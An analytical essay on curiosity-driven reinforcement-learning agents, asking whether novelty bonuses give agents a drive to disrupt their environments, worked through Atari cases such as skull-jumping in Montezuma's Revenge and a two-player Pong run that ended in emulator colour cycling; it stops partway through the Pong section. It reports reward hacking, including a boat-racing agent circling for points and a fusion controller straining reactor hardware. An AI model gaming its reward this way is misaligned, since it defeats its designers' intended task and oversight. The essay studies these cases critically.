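# Observed exploit-finding and environment disruption by intrinsically rewarded agents

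## How intrinsic rewards work, and what would count as a drive to disrupt

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that designers usually tie to a task, such as the score in a video game or reaching the exit of a maze. This kind of reward is extrinsic. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience, such as how unfamiliar an observation is or how badly the agent predicted it. Designers add intrinsic rewards to make agents explore, but some of the resulting agents have also prolonged games until the program misbehaved, fired at walls to make new images, or hovered near hazards. One reading of these cases is that rewarding an agent for novelty gives it a drive to disrupt or control its environment. A drive here means a disposition toward some kind of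 outcome that persists across situations. To judge that reading, we need to know what behavior the rewards reinforce and what evidence would distinguish a drive from a habit learned in one game.

### The learning loop and the second reward

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, give a compact description of the loop. Time runs in discrete steps. At each step the agent receives an observation, typically an image. Its policy, the learned rule by which it chooses actions, assigns a probability to each available action, and the agent draws one. Back come a reward, a new observation and an end-of-episode signal, a flag that marks whether the run is over. An episode is one such run, from the start of the environment to its reset. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected value of

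S = Σ γᵗ rₜ,

the sum of the rewards rₜ over all steps t. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes late rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 100 steps ahead is worth about 0.37 now.

When the learning algorithm receives an end-of-episode signal, it assumes that no further reward follows. An agent that receives a small reward at every step therefore has a reason to keep the episode going, whatever the reward was for. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) removed the signal from its experiments because it can leak information about the task.

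The loop works well when rewards come often. When they are sparse, an agent that tries things more or less at random may never find one, and so have nothing to learn from. The standard example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must cross trap-filled rooms to reach keys and doors, and earns points only after long, exact sequences of actions. DQN, an early Atari-playing system, scored 0% of the human average on it, according to an OpenAI blog post on the company's curiosity research. A designer can write intermediate rewards by hand, but *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) points out that this takes expert knowledge and often introduces unexpected errors. An intrinsic reward doesn't need this tailoring, because the same formula can be used in any environment.

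Most designers simply add the two:

r = rᵉ + β rⁱ,

with rᵉ the extrinsic reward, rⁱ the intrinsic one and β a weight. Researchers typically train agents on this sum and then judge them on the extrinsic part alone, according to Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*. So a habit that earns the bonus and leaves the score unharmed will not show up in the headline result. Somebody has to look at what the agent is doing.

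### Four formulas for novelty

Prediction-error curiosity, also called surprise, uses a learned model f that predicts what the agent will observe next. Another network, φ, first boils each observation x down to a short list of numbers, its features. The reward is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features of the next observation:

rⁱ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²,

where aₜ is the action. In the large-scale study, predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. The choice of φ is therefore a real design decision, and it bears on the question of control. One popular choice trains φ to work out which action led from one observation to the next. Such features keep what the agent can immediately affect and tend to drop the rest. If an agent with this φ spends its time acting on objects, part of the explanation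 is that its designers filtered the reward that way.

Random network distillation, introduced by Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, drops the prediction of the future. It takes a neural network g with random weights that never change, and trains a second network ĝ to copy its output on the observations the agent has met. The reward is the copying error:

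rⁱ = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖².

The output of g is meaningless in itself, but it is useful because ĝ copies it well on familiar observations and badly on unfamiliar ones. In a test on images of handwritten digits, ĝ was trained on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that other digit fell as the training set included more examples of that digit.

Visit counts are the oldest and simplest idea. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, the bonus is β/√N(s), or in some versions β/N(s). The trouble is that in a large environment hardly any state recurs exactly, so nearly every count is zero or one. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, got round this with a pseudo-count. A statistical model gives the current image a probability ρ, and a slightly higher probability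 ρ′ after it has processed the image once more. The pseudo-count is

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If ρ is 0.10 and ρ′ is 0.11, the pseudo-count N̂ is 8.9, which is equivalent to about nine previous encounters with the image. The bonus, 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), is then about 0.017, compared with 0.5 for an image with a pseudo-count of zero.

Nearest-neighbour novelty methods store past observations and reward the agent when none of them is close to the current one. They define closeness in different ways. Savinov and colleagues train a network to predict whether the agent could get from a stored observation to the current one within a few steps. If no stored observation is that near, the agent receives a bonus and the new observation is added to memory. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues use a graded bonus equal to one divided by the square root of the current observation's summed similarity to its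 k nearest neighbours in memory, where the sum acts as a soft visit count.

All four are novelty or surprise measures. Empowerment, which pays for influence over what the agent will later observe, is a different quantity.

### How the payments fade

Suppose an agent repeatedly enters the same unchanging room. In this example, with invented numbers, the room has a single feature of value 1, and the fixed random network also outputs 1 for it. The forward model and the distillation network both start with a guess of 0. After each visit, the forward model's remaining error falls by half and the distillation network's by a fifth. The count bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits, including the current one. The nearest-neighbour bonus is 1 if nothing similar is in memory and 0 otherwise.

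| Visit | Prediction error | Random network distillation | Visit count | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | under 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0 |

The speeds are arbitrary, but the values in every column fall. Experimental evidence also supports this. In the distillation paper, Burda and colleagues trained agents on *Montezuma's Revenge* without using the game score. The agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, but their scores were not consistently high because they had no incentive to keep handling objects once the results became repetitive.

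Real bonuses fade less neatly than the table suggests. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) describes bonuses that differ between states before training begins and become inconsistent again after long training. Researchers also commonly divide the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of its spread, which makes it shrink more slowly than the raw errors.

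Some intrinsic rewards do not fade. If the room contains a fair coin that lands on 0 or 1, the best forecast is 0.5 and the squared error stays at 0.25, so an agent rewarded for prediction error keeps being rewarded. This is a simple case of the noisy TV problem. Novelty rewards also return if the agent's memory empties at the end of each episode, because every old place counts as new in the next one. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues wanted their agent's rewards to return in this way. They multiply a within-episode bonus by a lifelong novelty factor of between 1 and 5, so the bonus remains even when the lifelong factor falls to 1.

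An agent therefore stops getting reward after a while from a disruption that has the same result every time, such as knocking over the same tower of blocks, but it can keep getting reward indefinitely from one that turns out differently each time. Describing this as a general reward for disruption ignores the difference between the two cases.

### Exploits, glitches and disruption

An exploit is a behaviour that earns reward in a way the designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, defines reward hacking similarly. It distinguishes flawed rewards from loopholes in the environment, but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. In one anecdote, an agent trained on the score of the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* circled in a lagoon, hitting targets that kept reappearing. The game had not malfunctioned, and the agent scored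 on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

A glitch is a fault in a game or simulator that permits something its makers did not intend. An agent can exploit a glitch, or stumble into one and gain nothing. Disruption is a change to the environment, or to its normal operation, that the task does not call for. It can happen without a glitch or an exploit. A robot that knocks over a chair on its way to the door has disrupted the room, even if doing so earned it no reward and the simulator worked correctly.

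Intrinsic rewards make these words harder to apply. An agent that is rewarded for new images and finds an easy way to produce them has done exactly what the formula rewards. People call this an exploit because the designers wanted novelty as a means to something else, usually finding the extrinsic reward. An experiment with no task has no such goal to judge the agent against, and no standard for what "the task does not call for". The only standard left is the normal running of the program. A crashed emulator is a disruption under any definition, but a block overturned by a robot with nothing else to do, in a room full of blocks, is a much weaker example.

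### Three claims inside one sentence

The claim that rewarding novelty makes agents disruptive can mean that the reward function rewards disruption, that a trained policy disrupts its environment, or that the agent has a disposition to disrupt that carries over to new environments. Each meaning requires different evidence.

One can calculate whether a reward function rewards disruption from recorded data, without training a policy. Suppose a simulated robot arm stands beside a tower of blocks, with prediction error as its reward. If leaving the tower alone yields an error of 0.1 and toppling it yields 4, toppling earns more reward. This result holds only for those features φ, that environment and that stage of learning. If the features do not register the blocks, for example, toppling the tower adds no reward.

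Counting fallen towers shows whether a policy disrupts. Even when toppling a tower earns reward, the trained arm may leave it standing because it never discovered toppling or because something else earns more. A barely trained arm that flails about will also knock towers over, whatever its reward.

A disposition to disrupt should be tested in an environment where the agent has not trained, with its policy frozen so that it no longer learns. If the agent keeps learning with the same bonus in the new environment and starts breaking things, the most likely explanation is that the bonus rewards breakage there too, and nothing need have carried over from training. A frozen policy that topples unfamiliar objects more often than a frozen baseline policy would be evidence of a disposition. The large-scale study reports carry-over only in the ability to get through levels, where agents with a learned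 φ did better on unseen levels of *Super Mario Bros.* than agents with a random φ. It did not test whether disruption carries over.

*Never Give Up* complicates the idea of a lasting drive toward novelty, because in its agent that drive depends on a setting. A single network learns a family of policies, each for a different weight β on the intrinsic reward, and the user selects one by entering its β. Setting β to 0 switches off the exploratory behaviour. *Never Give Up* includes this option because its intrinsic bonus never vanishes, so a policy trained on it alone would always remain partly driven by it.

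The test with a frozen policy is arguably too strict. An agent that keeps its bonus and keeps learning in each new environment could do damage without a disposition that carries over from one environment to another, as long as its reward function favored disruption in most of them. This is a reasonable worry, but results from one game cannot establish that a reward function favors disruption across many environments.

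### What to ask of each case

A reader first needs to know exactly what an agent was rewarded for, because papers use "curious" for agents that differ in almost every relevant way, including whether the bonus was used alone or added to a game score, which features it used, and whether the end-of-episode signal was on. Any of these can produce behaviour that looks like a drive to disrupt.

The next step is to find a baseline, an agent trained or run without the intrinsic reward. Bellemare and colleagues trained the same kind of learner with and without their count bonus. Within 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, at a time when most published agents scored close to zero. Only the bonus differed, so the improvement can be attributed to it. Weaker baselines support narrower conclusions. The large-scale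 study found that one type of curious agent collected more game reward than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. This shows that the curious agent learned something useful, but it shows little about what curiosity adds to other kinds of training. For disruption, the useful comparison is with an agent trained just as long on the task reward, since such agents also do strange things. Dharna and colleagues retell the case of a controller trained to keep the plasma in a fusion reactor stable, and no account of that case mentions a novelty bonus. The controller used magnetic coils meant for another purpose and put so much mechanical strain on the machine that the physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again.

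An odd outcome may earn reward itself, or it may accompany something else that does. In the Atari game *Bowling*, a curious agent outscored agents trained directly on a clipped version of the game score. OpenAI guessed that the scoreboard's unpredictable flashing after a strike attracted the agent. If so, the agent bowled strikes to see the flashing, and the high score was a by-product. The same reasoning applies to bad outcomes. A novelty bonus cannot have rewarded a crash that ends the stream of observations, though it may have rewarded whatever led up to the crash.

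OpenAI's post describes several behaviours in a sentence or two each, next to a clip. A clip shows that something happened at least once, but not how many runs went that way, how often it happened within a run, or whether an agent without the bonus would have done the same. The large-scale study does give curves, mostly averaged over three runs, but in the Atari games they track game score, not how often an agent did something odd.

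### Where the record comes from

Most of the cases come from research papers and the videos released with them, and most of the rest come from two collections of anecdotes. One of these, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), covers evolutionary algorithms, which copy, vary and select candidate programs or designs. The organisers sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. They give good reasons why such stories are rarely published. Surprise is subjective, the surprising result usually has nothing to do with the research question, and papers by convention report the final successful experiment as if it were the only one.

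*AI Finds A Way*, the sequel of August 2026, extends the method to the rest of machine learning. It has 26 anecdotes: 16 are newly documented, and 10 come from interviews, blog posts and papers that were already public. Its strength is firsthand testimony, because the researchers who ran the experiments often explain what they had rewarded and how they fixed the problem. But few of the stories involve intrinsic rewards. Only one of the six filed under exploited reward and score functions, the story about *Pokémon Red*, has an agent with a novelty bonus.

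Neither collection can show how common the behaviour is, because people don't submit uneventful runs. The 2026 call was for stories in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and the organisers also approached people who had already told them such stories informally. Suppose researchers do 1,000 training runs with a novelty bonus and 1,000 without one, and each set produces 10 bizarre outcomes. A perfect collection would contain all 20 and none of the 1,980 ordinary runs. If researchers noticed 8 of the 10 in runs with the bonus but only 2 of the 10 in runs without it, the bonus would appear from the collection to make bizarre outcomes four times as likely, even though the true rates are equal.

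The second supposition is plausible. People who train an agent on curiosity alone watch its behaviour because they want to know what it will do, while people who train on a score tend to watch the score. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that his team saw rewards rising in a *StarCraft II* experiment and thought training was going as planned, until they looked at the behaviour and found the agents running out of the area where they had control.

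Both papers nevertheless conclude that surprising behaviour is common. They may well be right, but their anecdotes do not establish it, and Lehman and colleagues propose surveying practitioners to measure how often surprises occur. A well-documented anecdote can show that a behaviour is possible and, if the reward function is known, can often explain why it happened. Showing that novelty rewards cause disruption requires counting how often disruption occurs across all runs, including the uneventful ones, with and without the novelty bonus.

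## Atari agents that avoided dying and stayed close to danger

Agents trained only on a reward for surprise learned to avoid dying in Atari games, although that reward contains no term for staying alive. Agents with a closely related bonus kept jumping over skulls and stepping between laser gates. Both behaviours depend a good deal on what the game shows after a death and on whether the learning algorithm takes that into account, so they don't by themselves show a drive toward self-preservation or danger.

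### Training on surprise alone

In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents only on prediction error in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of *Pong*, two simulated robot tasks and two 3D mazes, one with a television. The agents worked from small grey images of the screen. The researchers recorded game scores to see how well the agents played, but did not use the scores in training. They used PPO, a standard algorithm for improving a policy in small steps, and typically ran 128 copies of a game at once.

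Most of the highlighted score curves rose anyway. Curious agents whose features were trained to recover the agent's own actions beat random play in 75% of the Atari games (36 of 48). Agents with features from a fixed random network did so in 70%. An appendix gives slightly lower shares, 71% and 67%, for most of the training run. We would expect about half if curiosity had no bearing on the score, so the effect looks real.

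In some games the curious agents did worse than random. Burda and colleagues name *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, and add that in certain environments the agent seemed to be minimising its score. They suggest that the score in such games may have little to do with what is surprising, or that the agent may explore badly. They credit the successes to game designers, who lay out a sequence of new things to keep players interested. Points tend to lie along the same path. If that is right, a curious agent's good score depends partly on game design, and we should not expect similar results in environments that weren't designed to entertain a player.

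### Why the researchers hid the end of the game

To show how the end-of-episode signal can leak information about the task, Burda and colleagues describe a crude reward of 1 for every step the agent is alive and 0 on death. In some games, this is enough to produce a high score. In *Breakout*, for example, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The player earns points for each brick the ball destroys and loses a life for each missed ball, so a player who lasts a long time must be hitting the ball and therefore scoring.

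Prediction error is never negative, so when the signal is on, prediction error acts as the same kind of survival bonus. Negative rewards instead encourage the agent to end the episode as fast as it can. An experimenter who left the signal on could not tell whether an agent stayed alive to see new things or just to keep collecting small rewards.

Without a signal that the game has ended, the learning algorithm treats death as an ordinary transition and keeps adding up discounted surprise past the game-over screen and into the next game. The agents still avoided dying. According to the study, this is because death returns an agent to the beginning of the game, which it has seen so often that it predicts it well and earns little intrinsic reward there.

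In *Breakout*, the longer a player keeps the ball going, the more irregular the pattern of remaining bricks becomes, and the harder it is to predict what the ball will do next. When the player loses the last life, the game restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. OpenAI's post *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* reports that the intrinsic reward spiked when the agent saw a new configuration of bricks early in training, and again when it cleared the level for the first time, after several hours.

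This account is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate the role of the reset. It plots average episode lengths for eight Atari games and *Super Mario Bros.*, and longer episodes could also have a simpler explanation. A ball in play keeps producing things to predict and a missed ball interrupts that, so an agent has a reason to hit the ball even if the reset carries no penalty. The wall also returns only after the last life, so the reset is a weak reason to protect the earlier ones. Starting each new game with a different half-demolished wall could separate the two explanations. If the reset drives the behavior, agents should then do much less to avoid losing.

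### What dying costs

A small calculation shows how the reset can produce a preference for survival. Suppose an agent at the frontier of what it knows receives a surprise of 1 per step, compared with only 0.1 per step in the opening of the game. After a death, it needs 100 steps to get back to the frontier. The discount factor is 0.99. For simplicity, assume that these surprises do not fade and that the agent stays alive after it returns to the frontier.

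Staying alive is then worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

Dying is worth 100 steps of the dull opening followed by the frontier, which counts for less because it comes later:

0.1 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) + 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 100 ≈ 6.3 + 36.6 ≈ 43.

The agent does better by staying alive, so a learner that estimates these values well will avoid dying. Suppose instead that the opening yields a surprise of 2 per step and the frontier still yields 1. Staying alive is still worth 100, but dying is now worth 126.8 + 36.6, or about 163, so the same agent with the same reward function does better by dying.

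In general, write o for the surprise per step in the opening, f for the surprise at the frontier and n for the number of steps needed to get back. Then

value of dying − value of staying = (o − f) × (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ).

Everything to the right of (o − f) is positive, so which option the agent prefers depends only on whether the opening is more surprising than its current position. The length of the trip back and the discount factor affect only how strongly it prefers that option.

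| Surprise at the frontier | Surprise in the opening | End-of-episode signal | Worth of staying alive | Worth of dying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | off | 100 | 43 |
| 1 | 2 | off | 100 | 163 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | off | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | on | 100 | 0 |

The row with a frontier surprise of 0.05 describes an agent in a dead end that it has thoroughly learned. Dying is the better choice there because the opening, though dull, is less dull than the dead end. In the last row, the learning algorithm counts nothing after death, so surviving is the better choice even though the next game would be more interesting. The preference for survival in the large-scale study therefore comes from the reset to an opening that repetition has made predictable, not from the reward formula. Burda and colleagues make much the same point, writing that without the end-of-episode signal, an agent has reason to avoid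 death "only if it is boring".

The start of a game could plausibly be more surprising to an agent than the frontier, because some novelty bonuses reset every episode. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021) notes that if visit counts always reset at the end of an episode, the initial states will always earn the higher reward, so it resets the counts at random times instead. If a designer combined a bonus that resets every episode, such as the within-episode bonus of Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, with returns that continue past game over, an agent that had used up the nearby novelty could earn more by starting again.

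Agents learn to use death when it takes them somewhere useful, even without a novelty reward. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to travel to chosen places in *Montezuma's Revenge*. With no penalty for losing a life, it learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly. In *Pitfall!*, an Atari game about crossing a jungle full of pits and rolling logs, losing a life puts the player back at the left edge. In *TopoExplore*, Carlson (2026) treats this as a usable teleport and does not end *Pitfall!* episodes when a life is lost.

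### Letting curiosity run past game over

Burda and colleagues studied the same question in the paper that introduced random network distillation, where the game score counted too. The method's bonus is the error of a network that learns to copy a fixed random one. In experiments without the score, agents explored more of *Montezuma's Revenge* when intrinsic returns continued past game over than when they stopped there. One agent with continuing returns found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

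They justify the choice with the example of a player called Alice, who is attempting a tricky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. She will probably fail and get a game over, but success would greatly reward her curiosity. An algorithm that sets all future return to zero at game over could make her too cautious, because all she would really lose is the time spent replaying a beginning that no longer interests her.

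For example, ordinary play at the frontier is worth 100 in the first row of the table. Suppose the secret room is worth 300 and the manoeuvre works one time in four. If returns stop at game over, an attempt is worth 0.25 × 300 = 75, and Alice is better off staying where she is. If returns continue, each failure is still worth 43, which raises the value of an attempt to 75 + 0.75 × 43, or about 107, so she should try. Letting intrinsic returns continue past game over removes an automatic bonus for survival and also reduces the loss when a gamble like this one fails.

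If score returns continued across episodes, as intrinsic returns did, an agent could collect some points near the start, get itself killed, and repeat this in every new game. Burda and colleagues therefore trained two value estimates, one for intrinsic returns that continue past game over and one for score returns that stop there, and added them together. OpenAI describes a bug in the team's code that accidentally zeroed an array, which let score returns continue across episodes. The team found it only after wondering why the value estimate for the score looked "suspiciously periodic".

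### Skulls, laser gates and vanishing bridges

The distillation paper describes agents staying close to hazards in a short passage headed "Dancing with skulls". Burda and colleagues noticed this behaviour by watching their agents. Once an agent was obtaining all the game reward it could reliably get, it often settled into a pattern in which it "keeps interacting with potentially dangerous objects". In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off bridges that periodically disappear. The researchers saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*.

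That wording describes contact with hazards and does not suggest that the agents were trying to die. It also places the behaviour after the agent had collected the rewards it knew how to get. Little further score was then within reach, so the bonus had more influence over what the agent did next. The only measure of how often this happened is "frequently". The passage gives no count and no comparison with agents trained without the bonus.

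The paper's only explanation is that the behaviour "might be related" to the fact that dangerous states are difficult to achieve and are therefore rarer in the agent's experience than safer ones. An agent has to time its jump to be in mid-air above a skull, and a clumsy agent will mostly die or stay away. The copying network then gets few such images to learn from, so its error on them stays high.

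The paper contains some direct evidence that the bonus favoured close calls. Burda and colleagues plotted the bonus over one episode, the first in which an agent picked up a torch deep inside the level, and labelled the moments when it spiked. Eight of the labels mark narrow escapes from an enemy. Four mark the loss of a life, so the moment of dying could itself earn a bonus. The plot shows how the reward function behaved in a single episode, chosen for a different reason, and doesn't show how much of the later skull-jumping the bonus explains. Still, it fits their account better than it fits the idea that the formula rewards safety.

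The dangers here also move or change. The skull moves, the laser gates switch on and off, and the bridges appear and disappear. Combined with the position of the player's character, each produces many slightly different images, while an empty platform looks the same every time. An agent with this bonus might spend just as long near a harmless moving object. Making the skull harmless, or putting a stationary deadly object next to a moving safe one, could test this, but the paper reports no such test.

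It is also unclear why the behaviour persists, since jumping over a skull a thousand times should make the sight familiar. This may be partly because a policy responds to differences in reward. If jumping over the skull still yields a bonus of 0.02 and standing elsewhere yields 0.001, jumping remains the better choice even after both bonuses have shrunk. Burda and colleagues also rescale the bonus as it declines, which helps keep such differences large enough to matter. This explanation is a guess, and a plot of the bonus during a long session of skull-jumping would be better evidence.

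The way these experiments handled death probably also contributes to the agents staying close to danger. Losing a life did not end the episode, and the intrinsic return continued even after a game over, so an agent lost little intrinsic return by making a mistake near a skull. The team also trained agents whose intrinsic returns stopped at game over, but compared them only on rooms and scores. If those agents kept farther from hazards, that would suggest the behavior comes from how returns were calculated across game overs rather than from the exploration bonus.

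The researchers also replaced the distillation bonus with prediction-error curiosity and kept the rest of the method fixed. By the end of training in *Montezuma's Revenge*, those agents were going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of the one it had just chosen, a common way to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves. An agent next to a doorway therefore could not predict whether its next step would take it through, and the prediction error there never went away. This is an example of the noisy TV problem, and it involved no hazard. Agents with the distillation bonus had hovered near skulls instead. A general attraction to danger would not explain both behaviours, but the source of lasting reward under each bonus can.

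### Rooms and scores, then and since

In 2018, the distillation agents outscored average human players on *Montezuma's Revenge*, as well as earlier methods that used neither human demonstrations nor the emulator's internal state. They averaged 8,152 points in the main comparison, which ran for almost two billion frames. Average human players scored 4,753, and the earlier methods had reached about 3,700. In the same comparison, PPO without a bonus averaged 2,497, and agents with prediction-error curiosity averaged 400. In a larger experiment with 1,024 copies of the game, the distillation agents' average rose to 10,070, and every run found between 20 and 22 rooms. One long run on a smaller scale found all 24 rooms, passed the first level once and scored 17,500.

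The last two rooms were hard because they required saving keys, not quick reflexes. The level has six doors and four keys, each key opens one door, and the final room lies behind two doors. A player must therefore leave easier doors shut and give up the points for opening them. Burda and colleagues concluded that their bonus was enough for short-term choices, such as whether to interact with an object or avoid it, but too small to make saving keys worthwhile.

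Later agents with novelty bonuses improved on this only gradually. *Agent57* (2020) reports 9,352 points, though in an easier, mostly deterministic version of the game. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports 12,437 points for Agent57's successor, MEME, after a billion frames, and 8,666 for Agent57 after 90 billion. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) bases the bonus on a measure of how fast the agent is learning instead of the size of its prediction error. Its agent gets non-trivial scores within 20 million steps, while distillation needed 50 million.

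The large score increases came from methods that no longer train a policy to maximize a bonus. Go-Explore, the method of Ecoffet and colleagues, keeps an archive of game states it has reached, restores the simulator to one of them, and explores from there with random actions. A policy trained on the best of these runs averaged 43,791 points. When the archive also recorded the room, the character's position, the level and the keys held, the average was 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

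*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reports the highest average without that extra information, 196,312. Its search runs many copies of the game and repeatedly restarts failed copies from the most promising survivor. It ranks survivors by score and breaks ties by distillation error, the same measure of novelty that rewarded the agents that danced with skulls. Without the error term, the search did not complete the first level. In this system, however, the designers chose to count losing a life as failure, and the search abandons any copy that loses one.

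Their search also found a bug that gives agents a reason other than novelty to approach a skull. A character who carries a key and jumps from a rope onto one skull's platform loses the key and gains points. The key eventually reappears elsewhere, so an agent can repeat the trick indefinitely, and Mhammedi and Cohan had to mark it as another kind of failure. A viewer could easily mistake this loop for attraction to danger.

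*Montezuma's Revenge* remains difficult for an agent that must learn from a single running copy of the game and cannot return to saved states. Lintunen and Machado (2026) report the best results in this setting in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, but their agent, Wayfarer, had still not exceeded the human reference score after 200 million frames. Wayfarer first learns features of the screen that change slowly as the character moves through the game. It then learns a set of skills, each from an intrinsic reward for increasing or decreasing one of these features, rather than for surprise or rarity. In practice, this rewards travelling a long way in a consistent direction.

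Lintunen and Machado took two of these skills from a point in training when the agent had seen only the first room, and ran them in unfamiliar rooms without further learning. Both skills steered the character clear of deadly skulls. Lintunen and Machado call this kind of evidence anecdotal, and they selected the two skills themselves. Still, a claim about a lasting disposition needs a test with a frozen policy, and this is close to one. The avoidance that carried over to the new rooms may also follow from the reward, since a skill rewarded for covering ground gains nothing from a collision that sends the character back.

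## Two curious Pong players whose rallies outlasted the emulator

Curious agents prolonged play in several Atari games, and in two-player *Pong* they kept rallies going until the game stopped responding to them. The details suggest that the agents kept the ball in play because a moving ball is harder to predict than a motionless one, and that they ran into a limit, probably a screen saver. This explanation fits better than damage to the environment, although Burda and colleagues wrote that the rallies "break our Atari emulator" (the program that imitates the old console).

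### One learner with two paddles

In *Pong*, two paddles move up and down at opposite sides of the screen and bat a ball between them. A player scores when the opponent misses. The game came to the Atari 2600 on a cartridge called *Video Olympics*. The first player to score 21 points wins, according to the manual, Atari's *Video Olympics* (1977).

Burda and colleagues had already trained a curious agent against Pong's built-in opponent. To find out how much of its behaviour came from facing a fixed, hand-written strategy, they had curious agents control both paddles.

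The set-up is closer to one agent controlling both players than to the two agents the paper describes. The players share the early layers of a neural network and have separate final layers for choosing actions. In the released code file *wrappers.py*, each player has six options: no input, the button, or one of four directions. A single choice sets both players' actions, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 joint actions. The same file sets the game's own reward to zero. The agents learned from prediction error alone and received no end-of-episode signal.

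The score is meaningless when one learner plays both sides, so the researchers reported episode length instead. This is an imperfect measure of rally length because it also depends on the number of points played. A game to 21 has between 21 and 41 points, so extra points alone can only about double its length. Any growth beyond that must come from more time per point.

Stalling before the serve probably doesn't explain the result, because a motionless ball offers little surprise and OpenAI describes an agent that learned to keep the ball in play. Some of that time could still pass before the serve, since a player has to press the button to put the ball in play. Farama Foundation's *Pong* describes a later research version of the two-player game that prevents endless stalling by taking a point from a player who fails to serve within two seconds.

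### What happened at the limit

Mean episode length grew over training and then jumped. According to the caption, after a certain number of steps the emulator "starts randomly cycling through background colors" and stops responding to the agent's actions. According to the main text, the change of colours crashed the policy. The paper does not report how many games reached this point.

If the trigger was the number of steps, no single rally had to be unusually long. Thirty points of 20 seconds each would set off a ten-minute timer, just as one ten-minute rally would.

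The lost controls and the crashed policy are separate problems. No policy can play a game once it stops responding to its controls, but the new colours would probably have harmed this policy even with working controls. The agents saw the screen in grey, and the conversion gives green much more weight than blue. A background that changes from full green to full blue therefore darkens from 150 to 29 on a scale of 0 to 255. The researchers also scaled the images using statistics from 10,000 steps of random play, which probably never included the colour change.

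The study's tests on unseen *Super Mario Bros.* levels support this explanation. After training on a daytime level, agents with random features had an advantage on another daytime level but not on a night level. Agents with learned features had an advantage on both. Burda and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer on the night level to its different colour scheme.

### Whether anything broke

Atari 2600 games cycled their colours to stop a still picture from burning into the television screen. In December 2000, Classic Gamer Magazine reported that Joe Decuir, one of the console's main designers, wished he had patented the technique. In *Joe Decuir interview*, Stilphen (2005) credits Decuir with the colour-cycling code in most of the console's games. Decuir also programmed *Video Olympics*.

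*Combat*, another early game for the console, shows how such a mode can work. *Definitive Combat Disassembly* (Dodgson, Bensema and Williams, 2002) contains commented code for the game, in which a counter goes up about once a second and ends the game after roughly two minutes. The same counter then cycles the colours, even if a player is still holding a joystick.

Both symptoms match what happened in *Pong*, and a trigger that depends on the number of steps sounds like a timer. But the match is incomplete, because every game of *Combat* ends when time runs out, while Atari's manual for *Video Olympics* mentions neither a time limit nor a colour change.

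Screen protection could also start mid-game on other Atari machines. COMPUTE!'s *Atari Attract Mode* (1984) answers a reader whose home-computer games changed colour after eight to ten minutes of play. The computer did this whenever nobody had touched the keyboard for 8.5 minutes, and moving the joystick did not reset the timer. The reader complained only about the colours and did not mention losing control of the game.

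Screen protection therefore probably explains the colours, but it is less certain to explain the lost controls. The code of *Video Olympics* should settle the matter by showing what starts the cycling and whether the paddles still work afterwards. If both effects were part of the original design, the emulator reproduced the cartridge correctly and the agents did not find a glitch.

### Why a long rally pays

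As in *Breakout*, a ball in play gives the agent something to predict. According to the Atari Archive, a game history website, a skilled player can send the ball off the paddle at five angles, so a small difference in where the ball meets the paddle can change what happens next. Between points, little changes until the serve.

Some invented numbers show the size of the incentive. Suppose the agent gets a surprise of 1 per step during a rally and 0.1 per step during the pause after it. The manual asks players to wait at least a second before serving. That is about 15 steps for an agent that chooses an action every four frames, at 60 frames a second. If a rally lasts L steps, the average surprise per step is

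(L + 15 × 0.1) / (L + 15).

| Length of the rally | Steps | Average surprise per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15 | 0.55 |
| 10 seconds | 150 | 0.92 |
| 100 seconds | 1,500 | 0.99 |

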